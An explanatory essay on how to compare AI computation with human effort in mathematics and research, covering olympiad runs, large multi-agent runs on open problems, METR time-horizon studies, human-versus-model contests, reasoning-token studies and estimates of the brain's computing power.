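An entrant in the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize has five GPU-hours for 50 problems, or a tenth of a GPU-hour each. The Nemotron run used an average of 800 GPU-hours for each IMO problem, 8,000 times as much. The chips may differ, and writing a proof is harder than finding a number. But the Prize's five-hour limit is longer than an IMO session, so a comparison by wall-clock time would wrongly suggest that the Prize entrant put in more effort.

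### Does the same clock make the contest equal?

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing AI results with students' scores unless the conditions were known. He imagined an IMO team leader who gives the students several days per problem, lets all six work together, or submits only their best solutions. Students who would miss a medal under the normal rules might then win gold. He also imagined a machine that speeds up time for the students, giving them months to work within the four and a half hours. Running a model in a thousand parallel threads is similar to letting the students work together, while a faster chip has an effect like the time machine's.

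One reasonable argument for measuring machines by elapsed time is that the IMO measures people the same way. Some students think faster than others, and some have trained for years, but the IMO does not adjust marks for these differences. If the aim is to test who can produce six correct proofs by the deadline, a system that does so passes, however many chips it used.

This reply works better for fast chips than for many threads. A single thread on a faster chip is at least somewhat like a quicker student. But each student must also work alone, with pens and drawing instruments and without a calculator, so the contest fixes the number of people and their equipment as well as the time. A company that adopts the time limit but chooses its own number of threads follows only some of the rules. Limiting the company to one thread would not clearly be fair either, since a human brain also does a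 great deal at once and nobody knows how many threads it is equivalent to.

Under the rules published by IOAI (2026), the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, AI companies receive the problems when the students' rounds start, and each model has a six-hour window on each of two days. This schedule makes it harder for solutions to leak and lets spectators compare what people and machines deliver in one day, but it does not equalize the work done in those hours.

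The Nemotron team's token count is more useful than its time limit for judging how much thinking went into an answer. The SAT competitions rank parallel entries separately, which is fairer than ranking all entries together.

However, the amount of computation matters less to the result than it did in 2025. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the cheapest run to reach the gold threshold used the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost 12 cents and scored 30 points, the same as the Nemotron system in the contest. A run with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, and the Nemotron run cost almost $10,000 if a GPU-hour costs $2.

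Cline's test took place outside the official contest, and its single run scored one point above the threshold, which could be partly luck. Even so, a gold-medal score no longer implies a huge number of threads.

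## What developers disclosed about long mathematical runs

AI developers have used far more computation on open research problems than on olympiad questions, but they have published less about that work because no organizer sets the time limit or inspects the machines. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest figures for a single large run. The problem asked whether the equations for the motion of a three-dimensional fluid can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that they can by showing that a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

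The agents found a proof about 88 hours after the first one started. The group that found it had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, 56 times as many tokens as the Nemotron team's olympiad run. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

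The 88 hours cover work on more than one problem. On September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and some other problems it considered easier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that these equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid.

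OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. It moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof to build on, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one was ready. Its researchers had asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received some of these ideas.

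### From 88 hours to a hundred years

If all 10,000 agents had run from start to finish, they would have used

$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours}$$

which is about 100 years. Each agent would have written 13 million tokens on average, at about 41 tokens a second. The Euler group used at most about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months. The Navier–Stokes run therefore lasted less than twice as long as the Euler run by the clock, but used 176 times as many agent-hours.

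Forty-one tokens a second is close to the standard speed of several models on sale in 2026, so the published figures are at least compatible with one another. But the calculation is rough, because "on the order of 10,000" could mean 5,000 or 20,000 agents, and The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from about 100. If the Euler group was among the first to start, only about 38 hours remained once it had finished. Ten thousand agents running for 38 hours would total 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years. They could have written all 130 billion tokens at 95 tokens a second, which is also a normal speed for a 2026 model, so the token count doesn't determine which of the two totals is more accurate.

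The token and agent counts may also cover different work. OpenAI gives the number of agents for the group that found the proof, but the number of tokens for the whole process of solving the problem, which may include unsuccessful groups. In that case, 13 million tokens per agent would be too high. OpenAI also changed the model partway through, so the tokens from the first and last days did not come from quite the same system.

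The message count, about 270 per agent or one every 20 minutes, gives some idea of how closely the agents worked together. On average, an agent wrote 48,000 tokens for each message it sent. Agents did a good deal of work alone between messages but had many chances to learn from each other, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to a run like this.

The estimated cost is roughly consistent with the token count. At $50 per million tokens, the public price of output from GPT-6 Astra, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost of the computation at several million dollars. The agreement is weak evidence, because OpenAI has not published the internal model's costs.

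OpenAI published no FLOP figure and no parameter count. Writing 130 billion tokens would take 2.6 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and ten times as many for one with a trillion. Both figures leave out the compute for attention and for processing everything the agents read, which included web pages, program output and one another's messages.

### How long the longest chain could be

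None of these totals gives the length of the longest chain, but as in the four-hour example, the chain can't be longer than what one thread could write in the elapsed time. The table applies this limit to 88 hours at three of the speeds given earlier.

| Speed of one thread | Longest possible chain | Share of 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 16 million tokens | 0.01% |
| 103 tokens a second | 33 million tokens | 0.03% |
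| 750 tokens a second | 238 million tokens | 0.2% |

Even at the highest speed, a single chain could have produced at most 0.2% of the tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one chain would have needed 82 years to produce them all. The proof itself probably needed far less sequential writing, since the agents explored many approaches and most presumably failed.

The real chain was shorter than the upper limit, possibly much shorter, because agents also had to wait for programs to finish and for other agents to reply. OpenAI's figures provide no lower limit, so they can't show whether the proof depended on three days of consecutive reasoning or on a few hours of it that one group happened to reach late. To find out, someone would have to trace back from the finished proof through the messages and prompts that led to it and add up the tokens along the longest path, and only OpenAI has the records for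 this. The path probably begins with the Euler agents, whose proof went into the later prompts.

Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. They built a singularity from an infinite series of well-behaved layers, but the force in their construction was not smooth enough to satisfy the terms of the prize. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. So the 88 hours, or the 100 years, measure the effort of completing research that was already well advanced, and the fairest comparison would be with a mathematician who started from the same papers.

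### The run on an accuracy curve

Suppose researchers have measured a model's accuracy on single threads of up to 100,000 tokens, which take 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second. Suppose the model solves half the problems at that budget and gains ten percentage points with every tenfold increase. The Navier–Stokes run could then fall at very different points on that curve.

| Measure | Navier–Stokes run | Distance beyond the curve's end | Predicted accuracy |
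|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 88 hours | 158 times | 72% |
| Tokens per agent | 13 million | 130 times | 71% |
| Total tokens | 130 billion | 1.3 million times | 111% |

The first two predictions nearly agree because the agents wrote at close to the assumed speed. The third is impossible because counting the tokens from all 10,000 agents moves the run four more tenfold steps to the right, which adds 40 points.

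As with the hundred threads in the four-hour example, the correct prediction presumably lies between those based on the two token counts, but researchers can't tell where from a curve measured on single threads. To find out, they would have to run teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 communicating agents on the same problems. OpenAI used groups of about 100 and about 10,000 agents in the same week, but the groups solved different problems, so researchers can't determine from those two results what the extra agents added.

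### What other developers disclosed

The table lists the main figures for other long mathematical runs in 2026. Durations that developers gave in days are left in days. A dash means no figure is known. No FLOP count is known for any of the runs.

| Run | Time | Agents | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten proofs, OpenAI, August | — | — | — | about $2,000 |
| Zeros of the zeta function, Anthropic, August | 1.5 days for the main session | about 60 | 31 million | — |
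| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, Anthropic, August | 11 days | dozens | 6 billion | — |
| Euler equations, OpenAI, September | 50 hours | nearly 100 | — | — |
| Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI, September | 88 hours | about 10,000 | 130 billion | "millions of dollars" |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI, October | "3 hours" each, as a unit of computing | — | — | — |
| Finite simple groups in Lean, Axiom Math, October | 24 days | dozens | — | — |
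| 3-SAT algorithm, Anthropic, October | — | — | — | — |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude, November | about 6 weeks on the calendar | — | — | — |

For the ten August proofs, OpenAI gave only a dollar figure, and readers have disagreed about what it covers. OpenAI wrote that the "total number of tokens" its model used in solving the problems came to roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten, or $200 each, but Willison took it as the price of each proof. Sol's output costs about $20 per million tokens, so $2,000 would buy at most 100 million. If that covers all ten problems, each took at most 10 million tokens, which one thread at Sol's standard speed could write in about two days. On Willison's reading, each took up to 100 million, which would take about three weeks. The figure also covers only the search for solutions. People then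 used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the arguments into Lean, but OpenAI did not include the cost of either.

Anthropic's result on the zeta function shows that agent-hours can be a poor guide to how much the agents wrote. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of this function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a certain line. An employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Anthropic says the model first tried 650 ideas without success. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the earlier record of 41.6%.

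Sixty agents running for 36 hours would make 2,160 agent-hours, but the two sessions together produced only 31 million output tokens. That is at most 4 tokens a second per agent, a tenth of the Navier–Stokes average of 41. The agents ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks, so they probably spent much of the time waiting, and some may have existed only briefly. Estimating the tokens from the agent-hours at the Navier–Stokes rate would give about 320 million, ten times too many.

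### Formalization: many agents and a known plan

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents translated an existing proof into Lean, using a simplified version of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents used about six billion output tokens in 11 days. That is an average of about 6,300 tokens a second, equivalent to 61 threads each writing 103 tokens a second without a break, so the figures for time, agents and tokens are consistent. The final proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, or roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem.

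The agents worked from a shared diagram of theorem statements, with links showing which depended on which. Computer scientists use similar diagrams to find the longest chain of dependent steps, but here that chain would overestimate how much had to happen in sequence, because the platform stored each statement separately from its proof. One agent could presumably use a theorem while another was still proving it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that the final theorem went to the top of the diagram on the first day and that the agents proved it on the eleventh. A run that starts from a known proof is thus much easier to divide than a search for a new one, where nobody yet knows which intermediate theorems will be useful.

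The same document shows that the agents greatly underestimated their own speed. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. They had probably learned to make such estimates from texts about human work, and a developer who reported a run's length from the agents' estimates would have exaggerated it many times over.

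*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished it in 24 days. That is about twice as long as Fermat's theorem took with a similar number of agents, but without a token count one can't tell whether the agents also wrote twice as much.

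Even less is known about two of the year's most important results. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes a central conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. An internal model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, and the company published the paper and a Lean proof on October 27. The writing and checking took place in those eleven days, but the length of the search before October 16 is unknown.

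Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a timeline in Alpöge's letter, from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to the full proof on November 16. These are calendar dates, and Alpöge guided the work himself for part of the time, so they give only an upper limit on how long the model ran after October 6. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing the proof took. Its author guesses that it took at least 1,000 times as much as a smaller project of his own, on which he spent $1,300.

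The length of the Lean proof allows a slightly better guess. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives it as 17.4 million lines. The Fermat project used about 460 output tokens for each line of its final proof, and at that rate 17.4 million lines would take about eight billion tokens. The estimate is rough because lines of machine-written code vary greatly in how much thought they need. It also covers only the formalization, and discovering the proof may have taken far fewer tokens or far more.

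### Failed attempts and the cost of a success

Most of these figures describe runs that worked. If a developer tries $N$ problems, spends an average of $c$ on each and solves $S$ of them, then the cost per solved problem is

$$\frac{N \times c}{S}$$

A developer that reports only its successes usually gives something close to $c$. This denominator problem affects hours and tokens as much as money.

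OpenAI's October release is one of the few cases in which outsiders can estimate the computation used per result, including failed attempts. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. If the failures took as much computation as the published manuscripts, an average of "3 hours", then each problem with a result took about 32 hours. By Leech and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 20 million tokens per manuscript, that would be roughly 11 to 215 million tokens per problem with a result. The failures may have taken more than the average if the model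 continued until it reached its limit, or less if it stopped early.

It is not known how many problems OpenAI tried to get the ten August proofs, which it calls "a selection". If it tried 100 problems at $200 each, each success cost $2,000, and if it tried 1,000, each cost $20,000. Both figures are much less than the Navier–Stokes run cost, so the claim that some long-standing problems have become cheap to solve holds even if the failure rate was fairly high. But a mathematician who spends $200 on a similar problem would have a 10% chance of success in the first case and only 1% in the second.

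Placing a research run on an accuracy curve requires the number of problems attempted as well as a list of those solved, because the vertical axis is the share of problems solved. The October release gives a rough point of about 9% at the equivalent of three hours, based on 372 results from 4,000 problems, although OpenAI chose the problems and some of the results are only partial.

A fixed set of problems gives a clearer measure of the share a model can solve. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof and published every attempt, including the failures. It later judged that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct, and withdrew its earlier claim to have probably solved a sixth problem. Because the set was fixed, OpenAI could not leave out the problems on which its model did badly.

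Work on a single problem can also include failures. Several early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem broke down because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The 11 days and six billion tokens seem to cover only the successful run, although the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated ones. The 31 million tokens for the zeta function do include the 650 ideas that failed. That run produced a theorem but did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was its assigned task, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether one judges it by its result or by its task.

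OpenAI reported more about its failures in September than in August. Across all the problems it tried that week, its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, 2.3 times as many as for Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI took agents off the other Millennium problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked more promising, so those failed attempts did not have an equal budget. One of those problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved ten weeks later.

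## Studies that time people and machines on the same tasks

Nobody has timed a mathematician on the Navier–Stokes problem under the conditions OpenAI's agents had, so the disclosed runs cover only the machine's side of the comparison. A few studies have measured people and models on the same, much smaller tasks. Some used elapsed time for both, while others timed the people but counted the model's tokens or left its effort out of the score.

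### Equal hours for experts and agents

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR also ran agents built on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and compared their results with the experts' at equal budgets of wall-clock time.

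The agents of 2024 made poor use of long runs, so in RE-Bench METR let them split a time budget into several short runs and keep the best score. An eight-hour budget could cover four two-hour runs or sixteen 30-minute runs. Human budgets above eight hours were also split, so a 32-hour score was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. The longer budgets therefore add up the time spent on separate attempts, as agent-hours do.

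With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had probably tried many ideas by the time an expert understood the code. But the experts could keep building on their earlier work, while each new agent run started from scratch, and extra runs brought diminishing returns, as the formula for independent attempts predicts.

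That explains the experts' gain up to eight hours but not the gain from eight to 32 hours, which came from taking the best of several people's attempts. Four experts probably took more varied approaches than four copies of a model did.

The point at which experts took the lead applies only to the models of late 2024. AISI has since found that newer models gain more from additional computation than older ones, and the newest models McFadyen and colleagues tested gained less from splitting a budget into short runs. Both findings suggest that people would now need more than eight hours to catch up, if they caught up at all, although neither study timed people at matching budgets.

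### Measuring the task by the human clock

METR went on to use the human clock in a different way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combines tasks from RE-Bench with others in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and orders them by how long a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that can be written as

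$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human task time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the first estimate of $h$ was 4 hours 49 minutes, while the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58. On a task twice as long as its horizon, the model would still succeed about 40% of the time.

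The formula does not include the machine's own running time, so a 12-hour horizon is not evidence that a model can work for 12 hours or needs to. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go instead of revising it. METR does not publish exact running times, which vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the software around it.

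METR's human times come from people who were new to the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to work as fast as they could. For most tasks, it took the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Someone who already knew the project would usually finish sooner, so the horizon is closer to the work of a new contractor than to that of an experienced colleague.

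METR also excludes work that divides easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Human task time in this sense is closer to the longest chain of dependent steps than to total work. By the same rule, the hundred years of agent time that OpenAI may have used on Navier–Stokes do not make the problem a hundred-year task.

### How reliable the latest horizons are

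In March 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had been about five hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

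Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them is slow and expensive. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person usually differs from another. METR's averages also leave out people who failed, and accounting for those failures made the tasks look longer and raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

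Even if human time were measured perfectly, it would not be a uniform scale of difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

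METR published its newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on programming tasks may therefore greatly overstate the length of tasks, in human hours, that models can complete when the work has no automatic check.

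### How a token limit changes the horizon

Limits on how much effort a machine can spend on each run can still affect its time horizon. METR caps both tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. AISI found that on its cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly two hours when capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when capped at 50 million. For one model, raising the cap increased the horizon from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

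A fixed token cap stops the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. No model completed a simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. The cap also affects the measured rate of progress. Over a year of new models, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The cap made the models look weaker but kept them comparable with one another. Without the cap, the models succeeded on so many of the available tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. A horizon is thus a human time measured at a particular machine budget, and a developer who reports a horizon should also report the budget.

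AISI also compared human task times with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to succeed, on 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of its own. The number of tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. With an exponent of 1, the number of tokens per human hour would stay the same as tasks got longer. With an exponent of 0.7, it would fall, because a task ten times as long would need only five times as many tokens.

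Alongside this result, AISI gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than the fitted curve. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even if a one-minute task took 100,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 would give 240 million for the week. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which may have needed far more tokens. It supports a strong relationship between tokens and human time in these two fields but doesn't establish a fixed conversion rate.

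### Teams of mathematicians and a model on FrontierMath

For mathematics, the closest comparison is a contest that the research group Epoch AI held at MIT in 2025 and described in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems and could use the internet and write programs, but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, attempted the same problems.

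The model solved 22% of the problems, or five. The teams averaged 19%, with scores between 13% and 26%. Between them, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including all five that the model solved. Each problem is worth more than four percentage points, so the model's three-point lead over the average team means little.

The teams had a fixed time for the whole set, while o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI reports no overall limit for o4-mini in hours or tokens. The table shows what the published figures imply.

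| Contestant | Elapsed time for 23 problems | Summed over people or threads | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.5 hours | 18 to 22.5 person-hours | 4.4 |
| All eight teams, counting any success | 4.5 hours | about 180 person-hours | 8 |
| o4-mini, one problem at a time | about 2 to 8 hours | about 2 to 8 agent-hours | 5 |
| o4-mini, all problems at once | about 20 minutes at most | about 2 to 8 agent-hours | 5 |

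A team and a single thread of o4-mini took roughly the same wall-clock time, but the team used several times as many hours of labor. If 23 threads had worked at once, the model would have finished before the teams were a tenth of the way through. The combined score of the eight teams also gives people eight attempts to the model's one, so Epoch AI put human performance on these problems between the two human scores, at around 20% to 30%.

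These figures don't measure how long the problems take a person. A team that divided its 4.5 hours evenly would have had less than 12 minutes per problem, whereas Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and the hardest take several days. Participants who answered a survey had spent around 40 minutes on average on their favorite problem. The teams presumably left many problems almost untouched, and Epoch AI thought they might have done substantially better with more time. No team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects.

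Epoch AI estimated how people would score on the whole benchmark by reweighting the results for difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams combined. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, about twice the 19% it actually scored on the full set. The contest is decent evidence of what people and an early-2025 model could do in an afternoon, but poor evidence for how to convert machine hours into human hours.

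### Response times and reasoning tokens

Psychologists often treat the time someone takes to answer a question as a sign of how much mental work it requires. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), neuroscientists tested whether the number of reasoning tokens a model generates can be used in the same way. They gave volunteers and reasoning models seven types of problem, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, which requires inferring a rule from pairs of colored grids.

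According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed the volunteers to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires. Within each type of problem, the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Across types, arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) found a similar match in problems that ask for the most plausible explanation of some facts. The match was closer when three models could explore several lines of reasoning instead of one.

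A correlation of this kind means that problems that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. It can't be used to work out how many tokens equal a second of human thought, because multiplying every token count by ten, or adding 2,000 to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Problem | Person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
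| Easy | 5 seconds | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 2,050 tokens |
| Medium | 20 seconds | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 2,200 tokens |
| Hard | 60 seconds | 6,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens | 2,600 tokens |

All three models' token counts correlate perfectly with the person's times. Model A writes 100 tokens for each second the person takes, and Model B writes 1,000. Model C has no constant rate: it writes 410 tokens per second of the person's time on the easy problem and 43 on the hard one. Anyone who wanted an exchange rate would have to estimate it for a particular model and type of problem, or base it on something else, such as wages or estimates of the brain's computing power.

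*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at different reasoning-effort settings and found that the setting made no difference to how well token counts correlated with human response times. But a higher setting normally makes a model write more, so the number of tokens per second of human response time rises even when the correlation stays the same.

Researchers also dispute why the correlation exists. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the seven tasks, and in one condition removed its reasoning altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the latter. Vankov and colleagues suspect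 that models have learned to write more about difficult problems because the training examples for such problems were longer, whether or not the extra text helps. In a published reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that the reasoning is linked to accuracy and reflects how complex a problem is.

The cause matters less for timing than for psychology. A token count could predict human time even if half the tokens were useless, as long as the useless share stayed the same. But if a model generates tokens because of how it was trained rather than because they help solve the problem, more training could change its token counts without changing what it can solve, and the old relationship to human seconds would no longer hold. The volunteers also answered short questions, so applying the result to research that takes weeks would be a large extrapolation.

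### Problems solved with no reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens don't measure all of a model's thinking, because a model can solve nontrivial problems without writing any. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The models had to answer immediately, with no written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way and about 91% with 12,000 reasoning tokens.

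Greenblatt used METR's method of fitting success against task time to express these results in human minutes. The task times were estimated, not measured: Opus 4.5 itself judged how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. When the prompt repeated the question five times, the model correctly answered about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes, without writing any reasoning tokens.

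That result rules out any simple conversion rate between human minutes and tokens. The model did a great deal of arithmetic to read the prompt and answer, but its reasoning-token count is zero. A plot of its accuracy against reasoning tokens would start at 45%, and a logarithmic token axis could not show that starting point because it has no zero.

Greenblatt then added meaningless text to the prompt, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the model had to answer. The table shows how the accuracy of Opus 4.5 changed as the count got longer.

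| Last number in the filler | None | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 45.2% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 50.2% |

Repeating the question worked about as well, as did other filler such as rows of dots and Latin placeholder text. The improvement amounted to about a 1.3-fold increase in the length of problem the model could handle. Li and colleagues had explained why a row of dots did not help an earlier model, and Greenblatt found no benefit in the weakest models either. The additional positions add FLOP but no sequential steps. They probably help stronger models by letting the layers work on more parts of the problem in parallel.

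The effect levelled off after a few hundred numbers. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while repeating the question raised it to 68%. Some of the gain may also come from the wording of the prompt rather than the extra computation. Even so, Opus 4.5 gained six points from text that contained no reasoning, and in Vankov and colleagues' tests a model lost almost nothing on most tasks when its reasoning was removed. In both cases, an estimate of human minutes based on token count alone would be wrong.

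## Estimates that convert machine computation into human time

No study has timed people on a research problem as large as Navier–Stokes, so expressing a machine's run on such a problem in years of human work requires a conversion rate. Researchers have derived rates from the computing power of the brain, the speed at which people use language, the computation that models need for tasks that take people a known amount of time, and wages.

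### The computing power of the brain

The best-known estimate for the brain is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and summarized the results in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform any mental task as well as a person, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

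Carlsmith gave most weight to a calculation based on signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that learning would probably fit within this range too, and that other kinds of signaling would add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

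Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, whose function computers can partly reproduce. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the neural networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith took the higher numbers as weak evidence that his main range was too low.

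Others think the estimate is too high. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is already a very conservative upper bound. One commenter objected that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and that ordinary chips handle such scattered operations very differently from the brain.

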